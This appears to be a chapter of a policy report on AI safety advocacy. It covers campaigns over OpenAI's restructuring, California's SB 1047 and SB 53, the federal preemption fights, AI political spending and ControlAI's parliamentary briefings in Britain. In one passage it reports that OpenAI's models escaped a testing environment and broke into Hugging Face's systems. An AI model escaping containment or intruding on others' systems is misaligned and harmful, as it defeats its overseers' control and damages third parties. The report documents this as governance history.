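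In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman. ProMarket (2025), a University of Chicago publication, recounts that the board reinstated him within days, after investors objected and employees threatened to resign en masse. In this case, employees' leverage worked against the nonprofit. The episode also reportedly made investors more reluctant to accept the nonprofit's control.

OpenAI announced in December 2024 that it would turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The new corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would keep a minority stake and fund work in health care, education and science.

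Two elected officials could try to stop the plan in court. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charitable assets in the state. His Delaware counterpart, Kathy Jennings, represents the people a Delaware charity is meant to benefit, which for OpenAI means all of humanity. Jennings opened a review on 9 October 2024, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In October 2025, Bonta said his investigation had lasted a year and a half, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). So both officials were already at work when the main public campaign began.

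### Three appeals in April 2025

On 9 April a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. Their coalition, EyesOnOpenAI, grew to more than 60 Californian nonprofits, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). They wanted a nonprofit independent of the company, and cited the precedent of Blue Cross, a Californian health insurer that had given up its nonprofit status in the 1990s.

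Two days later, 12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, had brought against the company. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, filed their brief. In it, they accused OpenAI of betraying the mission that had attracted them to the company (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*). Four of the 12 had signed the "Right to Warn" letter, judging by the names in *Ex-OpenAI Staffers Oppose For-Profit Transition* (All Global News). The judge rejected the brief because it made factual assertions and did not help with the legal questions then before the court.

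The third appeal was an open letter to both attorneys general, "Not For Private Gain", which became public on 23 April. Page Hedley, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018, helped organise it. More than 30 people and groups signed, including ten former employees, specialists in corporate law, and the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart, Joseph Stiglitz and Geoffrey Hinton.

Not For Private Gain (2025) distinguishes building AGI from ensuring that AGI benefits humanity. Only the second is OpenAI's legal purpose. Delaware courts have held that directors of a charity with a specific purpose have a special duty to advance it. The nonprofit controlled one of the world's leading AI companies, and no sum of money would give it as much influence over AGI as that control did. The letter compares the plan to a nuclear safety charity selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good works.

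The signatories also warned the two attorneys general that they would lose their own power to intervene. As long as the nonprofit ran the business, they could step in if the business abandoned the mission. Under the December plan, only shareholders of the new company could sue it for neglecting its public purpose, and shareholders would usually want more profit.

OpenAI argued that it needed a more familiar structure to compete with its rivals, which could offer ordinary shares to investors and employees. Its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) told Bonta that the coalition had "serious misconceptions" about the company's plans, and that many potential investors had stayed away because of the nonprofit's control. The April letter argued that a charity whose purpose is not to win the race cannot justify giving up its safeguards merely because they slow it down, and that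 OpenAI had not explained why simpler shares required an end to nonprofit control.

This letter relies mostly on published documents, press reports and Altman's statements, including his 2023 testimony to Congress that the structure kept OpenAI focused on its mission, rather than on secret information from former employees. But former employees had worked under that structure, so they could say with authority that they had taken the promise seriously. Some also had the time and motivation to organise the lawyers, and it was harder for OpenAI to dismiss them as ignorant of the company.

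### From retreat to settlement

On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. The company would still become a public benefit corporation and would remove the caps on investors' profits. OpenAI (2025) said it had made the decision after "hearing from civic leaders" and talking to the two attorneys general, but it did not mention former employees.

The campaigners replied a week later that "control" might mean very little. A shareholder can usually elect directors, but those directors would still have to weigh profit against the mission. Not For Private Gain (2025) pointed out that there was no reported case of shareholders enforcing a Delaware company's public benefit mission in the decade or so since the law first allowed such companies. It asked the attorneys general to have the mission's priority written into the new company's founding certificate, and to give the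 nonprofit the power to dismiss directors or create some other means of enforcement.

In September the two officials sent OpenAI's board a harsh letter about deaths linked to ChatGPT, and told it that its charitable mission required safer products. Negotiations continued until late October, when the officials agreed not to oppose the restructuring in return for 20 concessions. The table compares the campaigners' main demands with the result, based on the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025).

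| What campaigners sought | OpenAI's plan, December 2024 | Terms, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mission ahead of profit | No | Only for safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit control of the business | No | Appoints directors, can dismiss them, and can halt the release of a model |
| A duty the attorneys general can enforce | No | Yes, but only over the nonprofit's remaining powers and the 20 concessions |
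| Caps on investors' profits | Reportedly removed | Removed |
| A majority of directors without a personal interest | No commitment | Majority must be independent, but the board decides who qualifies |
| AGI to belong to the nonprofit | No | No |
| A promise to stop competing and help a safer project that is close to AGI | Not mentioned | The company adopts the charter containing the promise, but its founding certificate does not |
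| A charity independent of the company | No | One director sat only on the nonprofit's board, with a second due within a year |

The most important gain was the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee, which can delay or stop a model's release even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, is not allowed to sit on the company's board. Directors must not consider shareholders' profits when deciding about safety and security.

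The nonprofit received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion. Press reports in January had suggested about $30 billion, or between 9% and 19%. Much of the increase came from OpenAI's rising value, since the earlier percentages would have been worth $45 billion to $95 billion at its October valuation. The nonprofit will receive more shares if the company's value grows at least tenfold within 15 years. The campaigners worry that this gives the nonprofit a reason to prefer speed to caution.

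Whether 26% makes up for the lost caps depends on how much OpenAI eventually pays out. Suppose the caps would have entitled investors to at most $1 trillion (an invented figure), and ignore the possible extra shares. If OpenAI paid out $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received about $9 trillion under the old rules, compared with $2.6 trillion under the new ones. If it paid out only $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received almost nothing under the old rules, compared with $260 billion under the new ones. Under these assumptions, the new terms are worse for the nonprofit once payouts exceed about $1.35 trillion.

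Former employees were divided between relief and disappointment. Todor Markov, who had signed the court brief, said the outcome was better than he had expected. Hedley saw "silver linings" in the safety provisions but noted that the two boards were almost identical. In his newsletter Obsolete, the journalist Garrison Lovely judged the settlement a relative win on governance and an enormous loss on the profit caps.

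### After the settlement

Musk's lawsuit went to trial in 2026. He wanted OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest early investor, to pay the nonprofit up to $150 billion. He also asked the court to remove Altman and dismantle the for-profit company (Michigan Public, 2026). On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony, the jury took two hours to decide that he had sued too late (Fortune, 2026). The judge agreed and dismissed the claims, so the court never decided whether OpenAI had broken its charitable obligations. Musk said he would appeal. The judge thought he would have difficulty because the timing was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's finding, the Miami Herald reported.

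Kolter testified at the trial that the safety committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed, and had caused other delays by requesting more information. He said the company had not resisted. The committee therefore has real power, although the public does not know which models it delayed or why.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a testing environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had taken a week to realise that its models were responsible. Not For Private Gain (2026) rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that only the mission may guide safety decisions. The paper could not establish whether anyone had told the safety committee about earlier warning signs, and it found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The campaigners also want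 OpenAI to disclose whether the committee reviewed its Pentagon contract.

On 9 September the nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI until 2021, as its second director without a seat on the company's board. The *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), written by critics, acknowledges that this met the condition about six weeks before the deadline, but suggests that public anger over the Hugging Face incident may have influenced the timing. The other nine directors still sit on both boards.

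The nonprofit is now the largest charity in the United States, according to a New York Times report carried by Slashdot in *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It made about $41 million in grants in 2025, according to *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (EconoTimes, 2026), although it had its new wealth for only the last two months of the year.

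OpenAI has filed initial papers to sell shares to the public. In July 2026, the EyesOnOpenAI coalition also asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, to pause the sale or attach conditions to it until the company fully discloses the risks of its structure. Two of the coalition's leaders explain the request in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Aguilar and Bracy, 2026) and report that Bonta's office has confirmed that it is investigating OpenAI.

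### Who changed OpenAI's mind?

The dates fit the campaigners' account of OpenAI's retreat in May, which came less than four weeks after the petition and 12 days after the open letter became public. OpenAI itself credited civic leaders. But Delaware, in its announcement, credited "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general and did not mention the letters. The attorneys general had their own lawyers, and Jennings had hired a financial adviser, so they might have demanded the same change without a campaign.

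Musk may also have pushed OpenAI towards keeping the nonprofit in control. In February 2025, two months before the April letters, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to defend against a hostile takeover by Musk. His lawsuit was still undecided in May, so OpenAI also had a legal reason to look more faithful to its original purpose, though the suit later failed.

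Investors had wanted a simpler company with no profit caps, and they largely got it. Altman said the May compromise was good enough that investors were "happy to continue to fund us", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge*. OpenAI let the nonprofit keep control, which investors could tolerate, but stuck to its plan to remove the profit caps, which could have cost investors far more. The earlier model of company campaigns would predict this outcome.

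But investors also gave the attorneys general much of their leverage. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, could cut its planned $40 billion investment in half if OpenAI did not finish restructuring by the end of 2025. A lawsuit by either state could easily have continued past that deadline. The two attorneys general could therefore put $20 billion at risk, much more than any protest or boycott of an AI company has.

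OpenAI also had leverage over the officials. Its executives had reportedly discussed leaving California, although Altman said he had promised Bonta not to threaten to leave. The first condition in California's agreement keeps OpenAI's headquarters in the state, and that pledge helped the company win approval, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Asianet Newsable.

The October terms are better evidence of the campaigners' influence than the May retreat. A defence against Musk would explain special voting rights, but not a rule that forbids directors to consider profit in safety decisions. The campaigners had asked for a broader version of that rule in May, along with a power to dismiss directors, and had raised the promise to help a safer project in April. The settlement includes all three in some form. A lawyer in Jennings's office called the charter containing that promise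 one of the key concessions. The officials may have come up with these terms themselves, but the campaigners had at least given them a detailed list of requests and the legal reasons for it.

The campaigners and the officials complemented each other most clearly, with the campaigners supplying arguments and the officials supplying authority. The former employees' brief failed in a court that did not want their facts, but similar complaints had a chance with officials whose job was to investigate. It is harder to tell whether the former employees and the charities made each other more effective, because they wrote to the same officials in the same month and either group alone might have been enough. Their aims also differed somewhat, since the coalition wanted a charity independent of the company and the former employees wanted one that controlled it.

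OpenAI's settlement with California should last longer than a voluntary promise such as Google's pledge on AI weapons, which Google could delete at any time. OpenAI can end the agreement only if the state consents, and a San Francisco court can settle disputes about it. The agreement still has a notable gap, because the nonprofit's control depends on a special class of shares that its board may give up after 21 days' notice to the attorney general.

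Almost all of this depended on OpenAI's charitable status. Google and Microsoft are ordinary companies, and Anthropic and xAI became public benefit corporations without a charity in control, so no attorney general could have used charity law to demand a safety committee at any of them. Former employees of those companies can still inform journalists, legislators and courts, but they would need another official with the power to block the company's plans.

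## California's frontier AI bills

A legislature can bind every AI company that does business in its state, which an attorney general enforcing charity law cannot do. California's legislature passed two bills on frontier AI, one in 2024 and one in 2025, and the disputes over them resemble the cases in the older research more closely than anything else in AI. Insiders and outsiders tried to persuade lawmakers, who voted on the bills, and the governor, who could sign or veto them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the stronger bill, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024 and signed the weaker one, SB 53, exactly a year later.

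### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final version covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and make sure it could shut the model down. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or enable a catastrophe, such as an attack with a biological weapon, and put reasonable safeguards in place. The bill would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, required outside audits, and created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee compliance, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025).

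In California, a bill's sponsors are the organisations that propose it and often help draft it. SB 1047 had three: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of a research group; Encode Justice, a youth organisation; and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy. They were insiders while Wiener was writing the bill. But Newsom decided whether to sign it, and the sponsors had to compete with everyone else for his attention.

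### How employees and Anthropic changed the text

AI company employees influenced the bill before making any joint statement about it. The "Right to Warn" letter came out on 4 June 2024. Two weeks later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the letter at the start of *SB 1047* (2024), its official analysis for the bill's hearing. The committee recommended wider protection for whistleblowers, and Wiener's bill soon included it. Under the new wording, employees could have told the attorney general or the labor commissioner about a model capable of causing critical harm, even if the company had broken no law.

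The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024) reports that the committee's recommendation also followed Vox's report on OpenAI's exit agreements. Employees had described a gap in the law, a journalist had shown how one company exploited it, and the committee had a bill that could close it. The bill already included some protection for whistleblowers, which the letter helped to widen.

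Anthropic had more influence on the rest of the text. In July it asked Wiener to drop a planned regulatory agency and to penalise companies mainly for causing harm, rather than for taking inadequate precautions beforehand. In mid-August Wiener dropped the agency, kept a smaller board, and limited the largest penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for one of the sponsors, attributed the changes to "productive conversations" with industry, academics and open-source developers (Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*).

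Dario Amodei then wrote to Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but that Anthropic was "not certain of this". Wikipedia's article on the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, quotes the letter. The sponsors had weakened the bill somewhat and got lukewarm support from one leading company in return. That support still helped somewhat by making it harder for other companies to call the requirements impossible.

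### Supporters and opponents

OpenAI opposed the bill, saying it would slow innovation and that the federal government should handle these risks. A supporter of the bill complained in *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211* that OpenAI's four-page letter did not criticise any specific provision. The startup investor Y Combinator and more than 130 founders wrote that the bill's "vague language" could "kill California tech", LAist reported. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked Newsom for a veto in its *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), saying the requirements were premature and duplicated federal work.

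Wiener had expected resistance but told Fortune (2024) that he "did not appreciate how toxic the division is". He published a letter rebutting what he called inaccurate and inflammatory statements about the bill. The opponents included prominent members of his and Newsom's party, including Representatives Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren and San Francisco's mayor, London Breed. Their stance made a veto politically safer for Newsom because nobody could dismiss opposition to the bill as purely Republican or corporate.

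The bill had an unusual mix of supporters, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk, the Service Employees International Union and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. More than 180 artists, mostly from Hollywood, signed a letter supporting it. In September over 4,000 people called Newsom's office and over 7,000 signed a petition, according to *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, an appeal to the bill's supporters. The Verge described Newsom as caught between California's two best-known industries, technology and entertainment.

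The Center for AI Safety, which sponsored the bill, commissioned a poll in which 77% of Californians supported requiring companies to test AI models for safety risks. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, commissioned another, in which 28% supported it and 46% opposed it. The Chamber's question included a warning that "state bureaucrats" could impose fines of tens of millions of dollars on small startups, although the bill's $100 million threshold excluded almost all startups. Critics called the wording badly biased. The Center's question was less flawed, but it asked about safety testing, probably the most appealing part of the bill, so the answers do not show how many people also wanted the audits and penalties.

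The Senate passed an early version by 32 votes to 1 in May. The Assembly passed the final bill by 48 to 16 on 28 August and the Senate agreed by 30 to 9 the next day, according to a later copy of the Wikipedia article. The Senate's 30 votes would have been enough to override a veto, but the Assembly's 48 were six short of the required two-thirds. The legislature had not overridden a governor in more than four decades, so the decision was effectively Newsom's.

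On 9 September 2024, AI company employees asked Governor Gavin Newsom to sign SB 1047. They wrote that the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks and that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for them. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) counted about 120 signatories, all current or former staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* counted 113, including 37 current employees of companies that opposed the bill (19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta). Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, also signed the letter.

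### Newsom's veto

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and accepted that a state law might be justified if Congress did nothing. He had two main objections to the bill. It covered only the largest and most expensive models, so it could give the public a "false sense of security" about smaller ones that might be just as dangerous. It also applied strict standards to large models whether or not anyone used them for risky purposes. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do.

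Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported the bill, replied in *Newsom vetoes SB 1047* that it mostly required a company to have a safety policy, publish it and follow it. The idea that the bill's focus on large developers was Newsom's decisive objection is also hard to reconcile with his later signing of SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and reserves most of its duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Newsom also noted in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, which gave him an economic reason to prefer a lighter law.

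On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that a group of experts would help the state develop its rules. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a computer scientist at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice. The group's final report in June 2025 recommended more transparency about safety practices, a system for reporting incidents, and whistleblower protections. The report did not endorse a bill, but it gave Wiener recommendations from people Newsom had chosen.

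### What SB 53 kept and dropped

SB 53 began in January 2025 as a bill to protect whistleblowers and plan a public computing cluster. The Senate passed that version 37 to 0 in May. In July, after the experts had reported, Wiener added rules on transparency and incidents. The final votes were 45 to 7 in the Assembly and 29 to 8 in the Senate, according to Fisher Phillips' *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models*. The table compares the law, as given in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), with the final text of SB 1047, the vetoed bill. Both texts are in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents.

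| | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, signed 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Duty to take reasonable care. For violations causing harm or an imminent threat, up to 10% of the cost of the model's computing, then 30% | No general duty of care. Up to $1 million for failing to publish or report, misleading the public, or breaking the company's own framework |
| Shutdown | Company must be able to shut the model down | No requirement |
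| Audits | Every year, by an outside auditor | No requirement, but company must describe how it uses outside assessors |
| Transparency | Publish a safety protocol, with redactions | Publish a safety framework, and a report with each new model |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Employees and some contractors and advisers | Employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents |
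| New oversight body | Board of Frontier Models | None |

SB 1047 would have allowed much larger penalties than SB 53 does. If a model cost $1 billion in computing (an invented figure), a first violation of SB 1047 that caused harm could have cost its developer $100 million. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company subject to the full law. Bad publicity could easily cost such a company more than the penalty.

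SB 53 is in some ways the more demanding bill on transparency. Since January 2026, large developers have had to publish a report by the time they release a new model, summarising their tests for catastrophic risks and how far outside evaluators took part. This requirement would rule out a delay like Google's with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but developers do not have to name the evaluators, which PauseAI had wanted Google to do.

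Wiener described SB 53 as turning companies' voluntary commitments into law. A company that breaks its own framework now risks a penalty, whereas Google risked no penalty when it abandoned its pledge on AI weapons. But a company can still weaken its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

The bill also lost some requirements in its last two months. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the committee's July amendments would have required companies to undergo yearly audits from 2030 and disclose whether they could shut their models down, but neither requirement is in the law. The July version also protected contractors who reported risks, while the law protects only employees with safety responsibilities. Other workers can still report violations under an older state law. The new law covers reports to managers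 and government authorities, but not to the press or the public, as the "Right to Warn" signatories had wanted.

### Did the failed bill help the weaker one?

SB 1047's sponsors hoped its defeat would lead to something. On the day of the veto, they said in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) that the bill had brought AI safety to the forefront of a national movement. One might see the bill as a legislative radical flank.

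The records support the more specific claim that the failed bill, SB 1047, probably helped its successor by forcing Newsom to take a public position. He said that California would act, then appointed experts, whose report Wiener used to write the second bill. Newsom would have found it awkward to veto a bill that closely followed his own experts' advice, and without SB 1047 he might never have asked for that advice.

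But Newsom may have signed SB 53 mainly because Wiener had removed the parts that companies disliked most. The votes fit this explanation, because the legislature passed both bills by wide margins and only the governor's decision changed. If a bill like SB 53 had reached him in 2024, he might have signed it then, in which case pursuing the stronger bill delayed the campaign by a year.

Federal policy had also changed. In his veto message, Newsom had cited safety guidance from a federal institute and possible action by Congress. By September 2025, President Trump had taken a lighter approach to regulation, and Congress had tried and failed to stop states from passing AI laws. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) describes these developments as background to SB 53. Newsom could now more easily argue that California had to act because nobody else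 would.

A fourth explanation, which is only partly true, is that the industry preferred transparency rules because they mostly required what leading companies already claimed to do. No leading AI developer appears by name on the official list of SB 53's opponents, but the list includes the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include some of the largest technology companies. Several trade groups had said in July that they would oppose the bill unless Wiener amended it, a milder position than their demands for a veto the year before. They seem to have disliked SB 53 less than the earlier bill, but still not to have wanted it.

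New York is a useful comparison because its governor signed a frontier AI bill without first vetoing an earlier one. The RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed penalties of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to remove the ban, cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million, and bring the rest closer to SB 53. The agreement kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and added a new office to oversee developers.

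So a state can pass a transparency law without a failed bill and a year's delay. In both California and New York, however, legislators began with a stronger bill and the governor insisted on a weaker one. Hochul also had California's law to copy, which made her compromise easier to write. The redrafting is a better explanation of why both governors signed than the contrast with a defeated bill, though California's new draft relied on an expert report that resulted from that defeat.

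### What employees added

The employees helped legislators most by giving them information. Companies and investors warned that the requirements were vague or unworkable, and few lawmakers could check this. Supporters could answer with a statement from people who built the models, which said that testing was feasible. The "Right to Warn" letter was even more useful because it came early enough to change the text and dealt with something its signatories knew from experience.

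The September statement came after the legislature's last vote, so only Newsom could act on it. His veto message did not mention it. The statement also did not put much pressure on the companies, because the signatories did not threaten to resign and so did not use the bargaining power that Google's staff had used over Project Maven. OpenAI still opposed the bill, although 15 of its employees publicly or anonymously supported it.

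Employees were also poorly placed to answer the economic arguments. An engineer can say whether a safety test is practical, but executives decide where a company invests and hires. When opponents warned that companies might leave California, employees could call this unlikely but could not promise that the companies would stay. Newsom had to weigh technical reassurance from a few individuals against economic warnings from companies, investors and members of Congress.

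SB 53 offers a rough comparison with the first bill, which failed despite conspicuous support from AI company employees. SB 53 was weaker, and it passed. Its official list of supporters includes unions, charities, safety organisations and the University of California, but no group formed by AI company employees, so a bill of that strength did not need such support. The employees' main achievement was probably the protection for whistleblowers, which SB 53 kept in a narrower form.

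### The federal attempt to override the states

While SB 53 was going through the legislature, technology companies were asking Congress to block such laws. Federal law can override state law, which lawyers call preemption. In 2025 a federal budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The margin exaggerates the opposition, because even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion in the Senate, voted to remove it after a compromise had collapsed and the moratorium was certain to fail.

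The coalition against the moratorium included unions, child safety groups, AI safety organisations and right-wing populists. Anton Leicht calls it "almost impossibly broad" in *The Flood*. Its members only had to agree that Congress should not stop the states from regulating AI, and could differ on how to regulate it. This partly answers Leicht's doubts about a mass movement, since a coalition with very different aims could keep to a precise demand when that demand was to block something.

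Agreeing on a bill is harder than opposing a moratorium, which groups can do for different reasons. If a deal needs the approval of ten groups and each has an independent 80% chance of accepting it (both numbers are invented), the chance that all ten accept is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

In June 2026, the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required audits of the leading developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The audits made this a serious offer to people worried mainly about catastrophic risks, because SB 53 requires none. But House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and unions and consumer groups opposed it.

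Americans for Responsible Innovation, a leading AI safety advocacy group, ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht, who liked the draft, thinks the safety groups' alliance had left them little room to bargain, because most of their partners would never trade state laws for narrow rules on frontier AI. The groups expected public concern to grow and a better offer to follow, so they had reasons to wait. In a letter a month before the draft, safety groups including Encode had joined unions and civil rights organisations in asking that federal law be "a floor, not a ceiling" (Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026)).

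President Trump tried to act without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed an executive order that told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argued that a president cannot abolish state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

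The administration could still influence states without winning in court. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before a judge had ruled on lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department. In Utah, a frontier AI bill by a Republican legislator, Doug Fiefia, died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable". Fiefia then won a seat in that chamber by defeating a sitting senator (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)). Federal and industry pressure did not stop every state. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 despite the CCIA's request for a veto.

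### Money from both sides

In August 2025, AI investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a political network that wants light regulation and a single set of national rules. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its largest donors. A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has substantial backing from Anthropic. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI groups spent $79 million on 68 congressional races in the 2026 elections.

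The biggest contest between Leading the Future and Public First was over Alex Bores, a New York state assembly member who helped write the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million, or 42% of what the two networks spent on primaries. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

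Neither network clearly benefited from the result. Leading the Future helped keep Bores out of Congress but did not keep his position on AI out, and Public First could not elect its candidate despite having nearly twice as much money. Bores thought the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Leicht, however, saw other politicians avoiding AI so that they would not become targets themselves. If so, money intended to help safety advocates could make it harder for them to find a legislator to sponsor a bill.

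By autumn the networks had become more cautious. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election. Most of the Republicans either side backed in the closest races lost. In October, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Public First's money also complicates the division between insiders and outsiders. Anthropic has given millions of dollars to a nonprofit linked to the network, on condition that none of it goes towards elections, and Amodei personally gave the network $1 million. Advocates of regulation now have money that the sponsors of SB 1047 lacked, but some of it comes from a company that the rules would bind. Opponents can therefore describe a safety bill as one company's attempt to burden its rivals, even when the bill would restrict that company too.

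No federal statute had overridden SB 53 by early December 2026. Trahan and Obernolte's newer bill, the FRONTIER Act, would originally have barred states from placing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan proposed letting more protective state laws survive, as the unions and safety groups had asked. She had not released the full text, and it was unclear who would decide which state laws were more protective. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). Trump can veto what they pass, and his administration has asked for a "minimally burdensome" national standard.

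## Briefing politicians in Britain and France

California could regulate AI companies headquartered there. Britain and France have few frontier AI companies, so campaigners there also want their governments to push for international rules. ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants to prohibit superintelligence (AI able to outmatch people and escape their control), has tried to persuade members of the British Parliament one at a time. CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, mostly advises a few officials privately.

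### ControlAI in Westminster

ControlAI started briefing British politicians in autumn 2024. Two staff members usually meet the politician, explain why they think superintelligence could cause human extinction, and ask for a signature on a public statement. Other politicians can check a public signature, so each new one makes it easier for the next person to take the risk seriously. Of the first 140 briefings, 126 were with politicians and 14 with only their staff, according to ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. Members of the House of Commons made up 42% of the sample, members of the House of Lords 35%, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures 22%.

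ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* asks for less than the ban the group wants. It says superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security" and that the government should keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. By 5 May 2026, 125 politicians had signed, 93 of them at Westminster. The signatories included roughly 7% of MPs. ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings by then and won the signatures with "almost nothing but cold outreach", according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*. That is about three signatures for every four meetings, though politicians who agree to a meeting are probably more sympathetic than those who ignore the email.

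ControlAI also has help from inside Parliament. In *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, Ahmed (2026) describes Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP now in the Lords, as leading the effort through the group. Des Browne and Beeban Kidron, who signed the 2025 letter to Google DeepMind, also support its statement.

The Lords held two debates on advanced AI in January 2026. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, claims in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (2026) that the group's work led to both. In the first, Lord Fairfax thanked ControlAI for helping him prepare his speech (Parallel Parliament, 2026), which gives the claim some support. The second was about an international moratorium on superintelligence. In November Ben Lake, another signatory, led a debate on regulating advanced AI in the Commons chamber. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating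 advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) called it the chamber's first on the subject, although MPs had discussed AI safety a year earlier in Westminster Hall, a smaller debating room.

ControlAI also drafts legislation. It worked with Labour MP Alex Sobel on a cybersecurity bill amendment that would let ministers shut down data centres in an AI emergency. It then wrote the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill with the help of a parliamentary lawyer, and Sobel introduced it on 8 September 2026. The bill would ban the development of superintelligence in Britain, restrict its precursors, create criminal offences and oblige the government to seek a global ban, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law, because they get little parliamentary time and usually lack the government's support.

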